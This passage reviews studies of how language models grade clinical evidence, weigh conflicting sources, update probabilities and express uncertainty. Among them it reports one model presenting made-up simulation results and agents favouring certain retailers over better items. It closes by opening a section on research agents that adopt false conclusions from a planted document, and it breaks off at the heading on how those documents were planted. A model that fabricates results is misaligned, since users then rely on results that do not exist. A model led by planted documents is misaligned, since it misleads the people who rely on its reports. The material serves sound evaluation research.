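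However, written reasons show which rule a rater applied, not whether applying it makes a claim more likely to be true. They also take time to check. Van Gelder notes that an evaluator must think through the alternatives to judge whether a report has dealt with them properly, which can be as much work as writing the report. In one study that Šuster and colleagues cite, professional reviewers took a median of 30 minutes to grade the evidence for one outcome. At that rate, regrading 40 claims in a research agent's report would take 20 hours, so a reader could realistically check only the few that the decision depends on.

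## Whether language models can apply clinical grading schemes consistently

A language model could regrade 40 claims in minutes and do it again whenever a new study appeared, but it is less clear whether its grades would be any good. Medical researchers have mostly tested models on one component of GRADE, the risk of bias in a single trial.

### Rating one trial

Reviewers usually assess trials with Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool, RoB 2. They answer set questions about how the investigators ran a trial, then rate it "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk" in each of five domains: assignment of patients to groups, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting of results. The overall rating is at least as bad as the worst domain rating.

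Four recent studies compared models' RoB 2 ratings with people's. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) used 100 trials from meta-analyses in leading medical journals. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) used one trial from each of 50 meta-analyses. Three of that study's researchers also rated the trials without seeing the published ratings. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Evaluation of Risk-of-Bias* (Nagao and Kawakita, 2026) used 180 trials from reviews in an obstetrics journal. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) used 97 trials from a single Cochrane review about preventing mental illness.

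| Study | Model and its date | Compared with | Kappa for the overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyrhi and colleagues | o3, May 2025 | Published ratings | 0.06 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Grok 3, April 2025 | Published ratings | 0.09 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | DeepSeek v3, April 2025 | Published ratings | 0.12 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Gemini Flash 2.0, April 2025 | Published ratings | 0.13 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | o3, April–May 2025 | Published ratings | 0.14 |
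| Gandhi and colleagues | o3, April–May 2025 | The study's own panel | 0.23 |
| Nagao and Kawakita | GPT-5, August 2025 | Published ratings | 0.36–0.40 |
| Liang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | Published ratings | 0.42 |
| Liang and colleagues | o3-mini, January 2025 | Published ratings | 0.44 |
| Liang and colleagues | GPT-5, August 2025 | Published ratings | 0.78 |

Nagao and Kawakita also tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These matched the human reviewers' overall rating on 45% and 43% of trials, compared with 60% to 62% for GPT-5. All the models in these studies are more than a year old, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the figures may understate what current models can do.

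In Gandhi and colleagues' headline result, o3 agreed with their panel about as well as published reviewers did. Its median kappa across the five domains and the overall rating was 0.33, compared with 0.28 for the published reviewers. On the overall rating alone, the published reviewers agreed with the panel better than o3 did, with a kappa of 0.36 compared with 0.23. With only 50 trials, the intervals around those two figures overlap widely.

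o3 was also stricter, rating 17 of the 50 trials high risk, compared with 11 for the panel and 6 for the published reviewers. The panel agreed with only 5 of o3's 17 high-risk ratings.

### Why kappa ranges from 0.06 to 0.78

Part of the spread comes from the model. On the same 97 trials, GPT-5 scored 0.78 and o3-mini scored 0.44. When Liang and colleagues set GPT-5 to do as little reasoning as possible, its accuracy fell from 89.5% to 77.7%, with answers grouped into two broad categories. But GPT-5 scored only 0.36 to 0.40 on the obstetrics trials, so the model doesn't explain all of the spread.

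Prompts and missing information also matter. Gandhi and colleagues' panel looked up trials in public registries. The researchers let o3 browse the web but told it to judge only by what each article reported, and it apparently treated missing details as signs of bias. In Nyrhi and colleagues' study, all four models failed to retrieve publicly available trial protocols, even after finding the registration numbers. The researchers then filled in the human rating for selective reporting wherever a protocol was missing. This barely changed o3's overall kappa, which was 0.05 afterwards, and they concluded that the models were too strict.

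RoB 2 amplifies a model's strictness because a trial can't be rated "low risk" overall if even one domain is rated worse than that. Suppose a trial deserves "low risk" in all five domains, and a model wrongly marks each domain down 10% of the time, independently of the others. The model would get the overall rating wrong 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵).

The human ratings are unreliable too. Gandhi and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which experienced reviewers reached a kappa of only 0.16 with one another on the overall RoB 2 rating. A standard formula from psychological testing gives a rough idea of how much this limits a model's score:

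observed agreement ≈ underlying agreement × √(*R*ₘ × *R*ₕ)

Here *R*ₘ is the agreement between the model's repeated ratings of the same trials, and *R*ₕ is the agreement between separate sets of human ratings. The formula is meant for correlations and applies only loosely to kappa. If *R*ₕ is 0.16, even a perfect model would score only about √0.16 = 0.40. Published ratings usually come from two reviewers who settled their differences, so the real limit is probably higher. Noisy human ratings can therefore explain why models don't reach 0.80, but not why o3 got 0.06.

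The formula also makes GPT-5's 0.78 look unusual, because *R*ₕ would have to be at least 0.78², or about 0.61, unless GPT-5 made the same mistakes as the reviewers. One review team had rated all 97 trials and probably interpreted the questions the same way throughout, whereas Gandhi and colleagues' published ratings came from 50 different teams. The Cochrane review also came out in 2023, so its ratings may have been in GPT-5's training data. Gandhi and colleagues thought this kind of exposure unlikely in their own study because o3 agreed so little with the published ratings, but that argument doesn't apply to GPT-5, whose kappa was 0.78.

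The models' weakest domain differs between studies. In Liang and colleagues' study, GPT-5 did worst on measurement of the outcome, at 0.31. In Gandhi and colleagues' study, o3 did worst on departures from the planned treatment, at 0.03, but the experienced reviewers in the 2020 study reached only 0.04 on that domain. Nagao and Kawakita's models did worst on selective reporting, where they matched people on about half the trials.

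A model can get the overall rating right and still misjudge individual domains, since the worst domain largely decides the result. These errors can misdirect an agent that uses the ratings to plan its next search. If the agent wrongly attributes a poor rating to missing data, it will look for information about the patients who dropped out when it should be checking who measured the outcome.

Models seem to do better with simpler tools. The four models that scored 0.06 to 0.13 on RoB 2 scored 0.27 to 0.39 on its predecessor, RoB 1, although the trials were different. In *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B in May 2025 with a newer and simpler tool called ROBUST-RCT. The models' agreement with three medical students' consensus ratings ranged from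 0.46 to 0.69, but the test covered only nine trials.

Those last figures use a different statistic, Gwet's AC2, which falls less than kappa when most ratings are in one category. The difference can be large. Gemini Flash 2.0's RoB 2 ratings had a kappa of 0.13 and an AC2 of 0.45.

*Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) uses disagreements between people and models to improve the checklist, whereas most researchers keep the grading tool fixed and vary the model or the prompt. Changing the checklist seems sensible when people also disagree with each other, because the wording of a question may be the problem.

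### Right ratings with unsupported reasons

GRADE's defenders value written reasons because others can check them. Liang and colleagues checked the reasons that models gave for their RoB 2 answers. For each answer, software found the five passages in the trial report that best matched the answer's wording, and GPT-5 judged whether those passages supported it. The passages supported about 64% of GPT-5's own answers. GPT-5's overall ratings were all correct when grouped into two broad categories, but the passages supported only about 63% of them.

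The true rate of support may be higher. Support rose as the judge saw more passages, so some of the missing evidence was probably elsewhere in the report. A claim that an article never mentions blinding is also hard to support with a quotation, even when it is true. But checking only whether GPT-5's ratings matched the experts' would not have revealed the problem.

### Grading a whole body of evidence

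A model that is too strict about individual trials can still reach the right GRADE level. Raters normally take off a level for risk of bias only if high-risk studies carry most of the weight, and even the 34% of trials that o3 rated high risk would not do so if all trials were weighted equally. A wrong level is more likely when there are few trials. In the drug case there is only one, so a single "high risk" rating could lower the evidence by a level.

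*Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) tested a tool called URSE on 115 Cochrane reviews. URSE's certainty ratings matched those of human raters for 63.2% of the reviews, with a kappa of 0.44. The tool applies an adapted version of GRADE through a Python algorithm, apparently without a language model, so its result shows how well fixed rules can match human ratings.

Risk of bias seems to be URSE's weak point. Its accuracy was 98% for the quality of the review's methods, 97% for the number of participants, 90% for I² and 73% for risk of bias. If these errors were independent and any one of them changed the final level, URSE would be right for 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.73 = 62% of reviews, which is very close to its actual agreement. Perfect ratings for risk of bias would raise this estimate to 86%. The match may be a coincidence, because errors can cancel out and human raters also consider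 things that URSE doesn't measure.

URSE also simplifies the rating of imprecision by counting participants, whereas a GRADE rater normally has to decide whether the confidence interval crosses a threshold that matters to patients.

Systems that learn from text can do poorly on grading questions that simple arithmetic could help answer. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 47 studies and reports results for EvidenceGRADEr, a trained system from 2023. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real problems a system finds with the share of its flags that are correct, was 0.78 for risk of bias but only 0.31 for inconsistency. A short program can compare I², a common measure of inconsistency, with a cut-off almost perfectly. It would therefore make sense to leave the arithmetic to ordinary software and ask a language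 model only the questions that require reading.

*AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, the GRADE Working Group's planned official tool. The group is also starting with rules and plans to add generative AI later. It wrote decision rules for each GRADE domain from its official guidance, had experts validate them, and built a first version on them. Its principles for the tool include transparency, compliance with current guidance and human oversight, and it intends GRADErater to support human raters, not replace them. The group is still evaluating the first version, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with URSE's, and it has not yet sought formal approval.

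Another group is building an AI tool for Core GRADE. Its article for the EBHC Conference, a meeting on evidence-based health care, lists what a human reviewer must specify and check, including the question, the source for patients' baseline risk, the threshold, and, if the threshold is the minimal important difference, the size of that difference.

Ana and Ben disagreed about that last item. If a tool chose its own figure, it would settle their dispute without readers knowing there had been one. An unattended agent could avoid this by reporting that the certainty is low if the smallest difference that matters to patients is five admissions per 100, and very low if it is two.

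Models sometimes give higher scores than people do. Altammami and colleagues describe two studies in which models scored clinical guidelines on AGREE II, a tool for judging how well a panel developed its guideline. In one, the models' scores were 12.5% higher than people's on average, with 95% limits from 31% lower to 56% higher. In the other, they were 22 to 60 percentage points higher, depending on the domain. The review covers studies up to the end of 2025, so those models are also at least a year old.

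Models can also differ when they use the same tool. *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* found that, among models from 2025, GPT-5 scored studies slightly lower than people did, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them higher. Gemini scored weak studies too high and strong ones too low. Raising every grade one step to correct for strictness would make some of these errors worse.

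A model may also fail to act on the quality of evidence. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked 284 questions about what the reviewers had concluded. Even strong models such as DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 were right only about 60% of the time. Models were more accurate when the reviewers had rated the evidence more certain, and all 24 were less sceptical of poor evidence than the experts. The models are old, all from May 2025 or earlier, but the results suggest testing both whether an agent's grade is correct and whether a low grade changes its conclusion.

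### Giving the same grade twice

A model can give the same wrong rating twice. Nyrhi and colleagues had a second person repeat every rating from a new account. On RoB 2, the kappa between a model's two runs ranged from 0.34 for DeepSeek v3 to 0.52 for Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3. For o3 it was 0.48, although its agreement with people was only 0.06.

Newer models seem to give more consistent ratings when run repeatedly. Nagao and Kawakita ran each model three times and found "substantial to near-perfect" consistency for GPT-5, even though its kappa with human reviewers was at most 0.40. A user who saw GPT-5 give the same rating three times might trust it far more than its agreement with human reviewers justifies.

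Models can repeat their answers more easily when the questions are yes-or-no. *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment* tested GPT-3.5, an old model, after fine-tuning it on human ratings. The model answered 27 yes-or-no questions about the quality of systematic reviews. When it assessed the same reviews 60 times, its answers to 18 of the questions never changed. It also agreed well with people, with a kappa above 0.60 on every question.

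A common remedy for inconsistency is to run a model many times and take its most frequent answer. In the formula above, this raises *R*ₘ towards 1 without changing the underlying agreement. For o3, it would raise the kappa with published ratings from 0.06 to about 0.06 ÷ √0.48 = 0.09. For DeepSeek v3, the least consistent of the four, the kappa would rise from 0.12 to about 0.21.

Using several models may not help much either. Liang and colleagues' three models, all from OpenAI, agreed with one another on departures from the planned treatment with a kappa of 0.86, but with the human reviewers at only about 0.65. The models may share mistakes, or the human ratings may be noisy. An agent can't tell which from the models' agreement alone, so it shouldn't count a second model as an independent reviewer.

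### Grades that models state and grades in their activations

A model's internal representations might encode how strong the evidence for a claim is, even if its answers don't reflect this when it is asked. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) looked for this gap in 22 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, including general, medical and reasoning models. All date from 2025 or earlier, and none is a leading commercial model.

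The study's dataset contains 45,134 short clinical claims, 20,611 of which had a grade that could be converted to GRADE's four levels. As a model processes a claim, it computes lists of numbers called activations. Tayebi Arasteh trained a linear classifier to predict a claim's grade from the activations at its last word, and tested it on 3,093 claims not used in training. Tayebi Arasteh also asked each model to state the grade in words.

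The study measured the classifier with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC works like the C-index, but on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For the grade "very low", it measures how often a claim with that grade gets a higher "very low" score than a claim with another grade. The study averaged AUROC over the four grades.

The classifier's median AUROC across the 22 models was 71.8, and it fell to 44.8 when the researcher shuffled the grades before training as a check. The models' stated grades were no better than chance. They were right for a median of 22.2% of claims without examples and 21.8% with eight examples, compared with 25% for picking one of the four levels at random. The median without examples leaves out six models that gave nearly every claim the same grade or ignored the required format. The classifier was right for about 47%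 of claims.

The gap in accuracy overstates the classifier's advantage because the classifier had learned from its training data how common each grade was, and the models were not given this information. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 had the grade "low", so always answering "low" would have been right 49% of the time. A rank correlation is fairer because it measures only whether stronger claims get higher grades. It was 0.34 for the classifier and −0.03 for the stated grades without examples, so knowing how common each grade was does not explain the classifier's whole advantage.

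However, the activations don't seem to contain a hidden expert judgement. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim scored 78.9, while the best score from activations was 75.7, from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B. Adding the activations to the words didn't improve the result for any of the 22 models. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the signal is largely lexical, meaning it reflects a claim's vocabulary more than the strength of its support.

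The signal didn't carry over to new material either. The claims came from three grading frameworks, and a classifier trained on two of them scored 52.0 on the third, which is about chance. The median score on unseen clinical topics was 58.0, and scores on individual topics ranged from 38.7 to 100. Scores were highest on topics where most claims had the same source, so the classifier was probably detecting the source.

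The labels are another weakness. Of the 20,611 graded claims, 19,870 (96%) came from Trialstreamer, a database that automatically scores trials for risk of bias. The study sorted these claims into three bands by score and labeled them moderate, low and very low. Their "correct" grade is therefore a single trial's rank on an automatic score, not a panel's rating of all the evidence.

The models also saw only the claim, without its source. Even an experienced GRADE rater could not tell from "the drug reduces hospital admissions" whether the claim was based on 120 patients or 12,000. The result is good evidence against asking a model to grade a claim from its wording alone, as an agent does if it grades its own notes after discarding the sources. But it provides little evidence about how a model would grade a claim given the trial report. Tayebi Arasteh adds that better prompts or some extra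 training might narrow the gap.

The study also used the activations to flag weakly supported claims, with an AUROC of 69.2, and a plain text classifier did about as well. Such a flag could be a first check that takes little compute for claims like those it was trained on. It would work poorly for a research agent, which moves between subjects and constantly rewrites claims in its notes. If the flag depends mainly on vocabulary, rewording a claim could remove the flag without any new evidence.

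### Schemes outside medicine

None of these studies had a model apply the Admiralty code or Directive 203, and their results are only a loose guide to how well one would. A trial report contains much of the information needed to apply RoB 2. The letter in an Admiralty grade depends on the source's past record, which the report being graded usually doesn't contain, and the number depends on the other information on file. A model would need access to both for a fair test of its grades.

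Directive 203's likelihood terms are easier to apply in one respect, because ordinary software can convert an agent's probability of 70% to "likely" without error. The test should therefore assess the probability.

A good test of the Admiralty code would have a model grade reports whose truth is known to the researchers but not to the model, and then count how many of the reports it graded 2, and how many it graded 4, were true. Agreement with trained officers would be a poor target because their own number grades are often wrong.

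## How language models weigh sources and revise their estimates

Most research agents have no grading scheme to follow. When two documents disagree, the language model still has to favour one, and researchers have found regular patterns in its choices. In these studies, a "preference" for a source means only that the model picks that source's answer more often when the alternatives are otherwise equal.

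### When two sources disagree

For *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) built 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about people, buildings and other things that don't exist. Two tables might, for example, give different nationalities for the same invented person. The models couldn't fall back on anything they had learned in training, and neither answer was more plausible than the other. Thirteen open-weight models chose between the answers, first without sources and then with an invented source attached to each table. The researchers measured how far the sources moved the probability of an answer:

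source preference = P(answer A | tables with sources) − P(answer A | tables without sources)

They ran every pair in both orders, because models also favour a table for its position.

All 13 models preferred a fact with a source to one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media accounts last. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

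This ranking is a reasonable default for facts such as dates of birth, but the study can't show that it makes models more accurate, because neither answer was ever true. Given two unsourced tables, the right response is that the question can't be answered. When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, eight of the 13 models gave it less than 10% of the probability.

Asking a model which source is more credible doesn't reliably predict its choices. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the direct question produced the same preference as the model's behaviour, but stronger. In 38, it produced the opposite preference. A designer who asks an agent to rank its sources could therefore approve a ranking that the agent doesn't follow.

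### Repetition

Schuster and colleagues then presented a single government table supporting one answer and social media accounts supporting the other. The layout of the evidence mattered more than the number of accounts.

| Support for the social media answer | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 34 points |
| One account, with its table printed twice | 30 points |
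| Two accounts named above a single table | 6 points |

Printing the same table twice made every model switch from the government's answer to the social media answer, even though a repeated table can't be independent corroboration. When two accounts were named above a single table, the models kept the government's answer, although a second account might be independent corroboration. In the hypothetical drug case, the press release and the two news articles are laid out like the repeated tables that changed the models' answers.

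Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without the repeated table worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79% when a government source was set against an unsourced table. It also weakened the model's preference for the government source by about a quarter.

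All 13 models are old and had to answer without reasoning first, so a current agent may do better. But the test was easier than real research in one way, because the repeated tables were identical and simple software could have deleted the copies. News articles based on a press release usually reword it, which makes copies harder to find.

### Reliable sources and familiar names

Preferring a well-known source is useful if that source has a good track record. The Admiralty system's letter grade for source reliability depends on the same idea. Some of the models' preferences do match reliability, at least roughly.

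Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three models the text of 2,302 news sites' home pages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, whose staff assess news outlets. The models identified 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. The models also agreed with Media Bias/Fact Check more than 90% of the time on outlets it rates as high or low in credibility.

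The models did worse on the rest. GPT-4o mini called 75% of the medium-credibility outlets unreliable, and Gemini 1.5 Flash split them about evenly between "reliable" and "unreliable". Those were the only two labels, and neither fits a medium-credibility outlet. All three models also mislabeled reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable much more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones.

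GPT-4o mini rejected 33% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable. If a search returned 90 pages from reliable outlets and 10 from unreliable ones, a filter with that error rate would discard about 30 good pages to remove at most 10 bad ones. The model dates from 2024, so the figure is out of date, but a designer should still measure how often a model rejects reliable sources and accepts unreliable ones before using it as a filter.

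In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) isolated the effect of an outlet's name by showing vision-language models, which read images as well as text, screenshots of news articles and changing only the masthead. They asked the models whether the news source was credible. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" ranged from about 1% for the *National Enquirer* to 99.8% for the *New York Times*. The model's ranking of eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, though the small sample makes the 95% interval wide, from 0.26 to 1.00.

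The *Daily Mail* was an exception. The model put it at 81%, above the *Daily Mirror* at 74%, although Media Bias/Fact Check ranks the *Mirror* higher and gives the *Mail* a low rating. A good masthead could also outweigh warning signs in the articles themselves. This is partly reasonable, because the question was about the source, not the article. But a logo or a bare domain name had a similar effect to the printed name, so a fake site that copied a newspaper's logo might also benefit from its reputation.

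Agents that choose items for users provide the clearest evidence of source preferences that go beyond quality. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models search the live web for products, hotels and scholarly papers. The researchers compared items from different sites that met the same requirements, and showed the models each list in every rotation so that position couldn't explain their choices. All 12 models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar shop. Ten favoured Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

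The researchers also paired items where only one met an extra requirement, and counted only the cases in which the agent chose exactly one of the two. The typical agent chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better item came from a disfavoured one, 19% when both sites were neutral, and 2% when the favoured and disfavoured sites were swapped.

A language model judged which requirements each item met from its title and snippet alone, so it may have missed real advantages of the favoured sites, such as easier refunds. But agents also chose the same item more often when it carried a favoured site's name, so the name itself had an effect. Hiding names and addresses weakened the preferences, as did supplying missing details about the items.

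The Admiralty code has analysts judge a source's reliability separately from the credibility of its information. Software could apply this rule by removing the source's name before a model assigns the credibility number, and using another model call to assign the reliability letter from the source's record. The model assigning the number might still recognise the source by its style. It would also need to know which documents share an origin to judge corroboration, so the software would have to supply that information separately.

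### Whether models update in proportion to evidence

Once an agent has decided how strong a piece of evidence is, it has to adjust its probability estimate by the right amount. Models given time to reason now do this well when someone else tells them how strong the evidence is.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested how language models revise their estimates using ProteinWorld, a set of invented scientific problems. The model must identify which of eight fictional classes a protein belongs to. It receives the starting probability of each class and the probability of each measurement for each class, then chooses six experiments one at a time. Without reasoning, all five models gave the true class far less probability than an ideal Bayesian did, with an average gap above 30 percentage points by the end. With reasoning, the three newer models came close to the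 ideal Bayesian's probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B matched them throughout.

In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly called for a simulation, but it had no way to run one and reported made-up results. When given a Python tool, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the ideal. A research agent that has to combine uncertain evidence should therefore be able to run code, and its log should show that the code ran.

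ProteinWorld contains no doubtful sources. In an equivalent test for the drug, the agent would be given the abstract's likelihood ratio of 3 and would have to update its estimate from 25% to 50%. It is harder to work out that the ratio is 3 and that the press release adds nothing.

*BayesBench* shows that a model can also lose accuracy when it uses what it has learned from the evidence to make a prediction. Jiang and Efroni (2026) tested seven models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters over several turns of conversation. Larger models were better at inferring a hidden quantity from the evidence, but this didn't reliably make them better at predicting what would happen next.

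Good arithmetic doesn't guarantee that an agent's estimates are consistent with each other. Filbry and colleagues tested consistency with Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. If a model gives a team a 60% chance of winning and a 50% chance of not winning, someone who bets on both at those prices spends 1.10 to get back 1.00. When the researchers asked related questions in separate chats, nearly every model broke nearly every rule of probability they tested in more than half of cases. When they asked the same questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30.

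Systems that run several search agents in parallel can produce inconsistent estimates, since each agent works in its own context. One might put a drug's chance of working at 60% while another puts its chance of failing at 50%. Filbry and colleagues suggest keeping an explicit record of beliefs that carries over between conversations.

### Whether an early view sticks

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence should not affect the final probability, but language models don't always follow this rule. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models judged the probability of a conviction over three rounds of evidence. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, their estimates fell sharply, even when the prompt told them to use Bayesian updating.

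Evidence that favours a claim even weakly should raise its probability. Suppose that after one favourable study, the probability that a drug works is 50%. If a poor second study with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 also favours the drug, the probability should rise to about 55%. A model that in effect averaged the strength of the studies would lower it instead, and an agent that kept reading would lose confidence just because the later sources were weaker.

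Entrenchment occurs when an early view resists later evidence. The closest evidence of it in language models comes from *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a study of games in which players have incomplete information. Over long games, the models' belief updates became smaller and matched ideal Bayesian updates less closely.

Smaller changes alone don't show that a model is updating too little, because a probability already near 0% or 100% usually moves less. It is more worrying that the changes also matched the ideal ones less closely. But neither study tested whether a research agent keeps a conclusion it has already drafted despite contrary evidence.

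One possible safeguard is to hide the agent's current estimate while it weighs new evidence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a version of a forecasting agent in which software removes the running probability from the model's notes before the model estimates how strong a new search result is. The software then updates the odds itself. The method still depends on the model to detect when results overlap.

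### Training on Bayesian examples

Training can make a model's updates more Bayesian, at least on a narrow task. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. It has to work out how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

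One copy of Gemma 2 9B was trained on the flights the user preferred, and a second on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including the mistaken ones. The second copy agreed with the assistant's best choice 84% of the time, and the first 69%. The model without this training was near the chance level of 33%.

Measuring agreement with the assistant favours the model trained on the assistant's recommendations, but the other results also support that training. When that model was wrong, it leaned more towards the assistant's second choice than its last, and its uncertainty followed the assistant's more closely than that of the model trained on true answers (a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.30). True answers probably worked less well because they contain information the model couldn't have had. In the first round no model can know what the user wants, so training on the true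 choice rewards a lucky guess, while the Bayesian assistant's recommendation shows how to choose with little evidence.

A research agent trained only on whether its final answers were right might learn the same habit of guessing. But the flight task is very different from research, because the user normally chooses according to fixed preferences and the model doesn't have to learn whether its information is reliable.

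### What models mean by "likely"

Agents usually pass on their estimates in words, and the reader may be a person, another model or the same model later. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions of probability into numbers and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, but tended to give higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at 51% on average and people at 37%.

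Earlier results were similar. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-4 differed from people on 12 of 17 expressions of uncertainty, with a 15-point gap for "likely". *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" to mean 80% while its reader takes it to mean about 65%.

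People's readings don't always match Directive 203 either. The middle column below gives median answers from a survey of 123 people, reprinted in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022).

| Expression | People's median | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–5% |
| Improbable | 10% | 20–45% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 20–45% |
| Likely | 70% | 55–80% |
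| Probable | 70% | 55–80% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 95–99% |

The directive gives "improbable" and "unlikely" the same probability band, but people put "improbable" well below it. A model that assigns "improbable" a higher probability than people do may be closer to the directive. Since a model can't match both people and the directive, the agent's designer has to decide which readers its reports are for. The proposed American band of 30–50% for "possible" raises a similar problem because it would include people's average of 37% but not the models' 51%.

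Petridis and colleagues also tested whether a model interprets its own wording consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching expression, and then asked in a new query what number that expression meant. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano. Answering 50% every time would give an average error of about 25 points.

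For comparison, suppose an analyst used Directive 203's seven probability bands perfectly and the reader took the middle of each band. If every probability is equally common, the average error within a band is a quarter of its width, which averages about 4.6 percentage points over the whole scale. The best model's error was therefore about as large as the error from using the directive's vocabulary perfectly. The small models' errors were far larger, so a designer who uses a small model to compress an agent's notes should have it copy the number along with the word.

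Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers steadier, but it also produced some strange errors. One model, gpt-oss-20b, gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often the prompt's wording would occur in ordinary text.

Even if everyone agreed on the probability each expression stands for, a model's words might not reflect how often it is right. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used human readings of 115 expressions to score the confidence in models' answers. More confident wording went with correct answers more often than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where its wording did worse than chance. The researchers then used each model's record of correct answers to work out what its words should mean.

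### Why good forecasting is not enough

AI systems have become very good at forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. In spring 2025 the gap was 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another test.

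On knowledge tests, leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, takes the questions a model can't answer correctly and measures how often it guesses instead of declining to answer. In October 2026 the firm reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

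A model with a low guessing rate may still know little. The lowest rate on the firm's leaderboard, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A model that knows 67% of the answers and guesses on half of the rest gets 16.5% of all questions wrong. One that knows 5% and guesses on 1% of the rest is of little use, though it gets only about 1% wrong.

The two results are compatible because forecasters must give a probability for every question. A forecaster with no information can write 50% or use a base rate and lose little. A research agent in the same position should say that it doesn't know, which it can't practice in a forecasting tournament.

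Forecasters can also do well without judging individual sources. On ForecastBench, some questions come with the current price from a prediction market, which already combines many people's views. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it, so a bot that copied the price would look skilled without reading any articles.

An agent can be well calibrated without using its sources. For example, if a quarter of drugs work, an agent that gives every drug a 25% chance of working is perfectly calibrated, even if it ignores every trial.

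An average score can also hide a few serious mistakes. Suppose a bot forecasts 100 events, and a false article raises its estimate from 30% to 90% for two that don't happen. Its Brier score on each of those two worsens from 0.09 to 0.81, but its average worsens by only about 0.014. The bot would still look like a good forecaster, but a user who had asked only one of those two questions would get a confident wrong answer. To detect this weakness, researchers would have to ask the bot the same question with and without the doubtful article and measure how far its answer moved.

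## How weakly sourced claims become working assumptions

In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues gave research agents the same tasks with and without a false document among the search results, and counted the finished reports in which the agent endorsed the document's conclusion as its own. The share of such reports, which they call the false-conclusion adoption rate, was 0% without a false document and averaged 54.7% with one.

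An agent can go wrong at any step between finding such a document and relying on it: when it selects pages, takes notes, summarises, writes the synthesis or acts.

### How the researchers planted false conclusions

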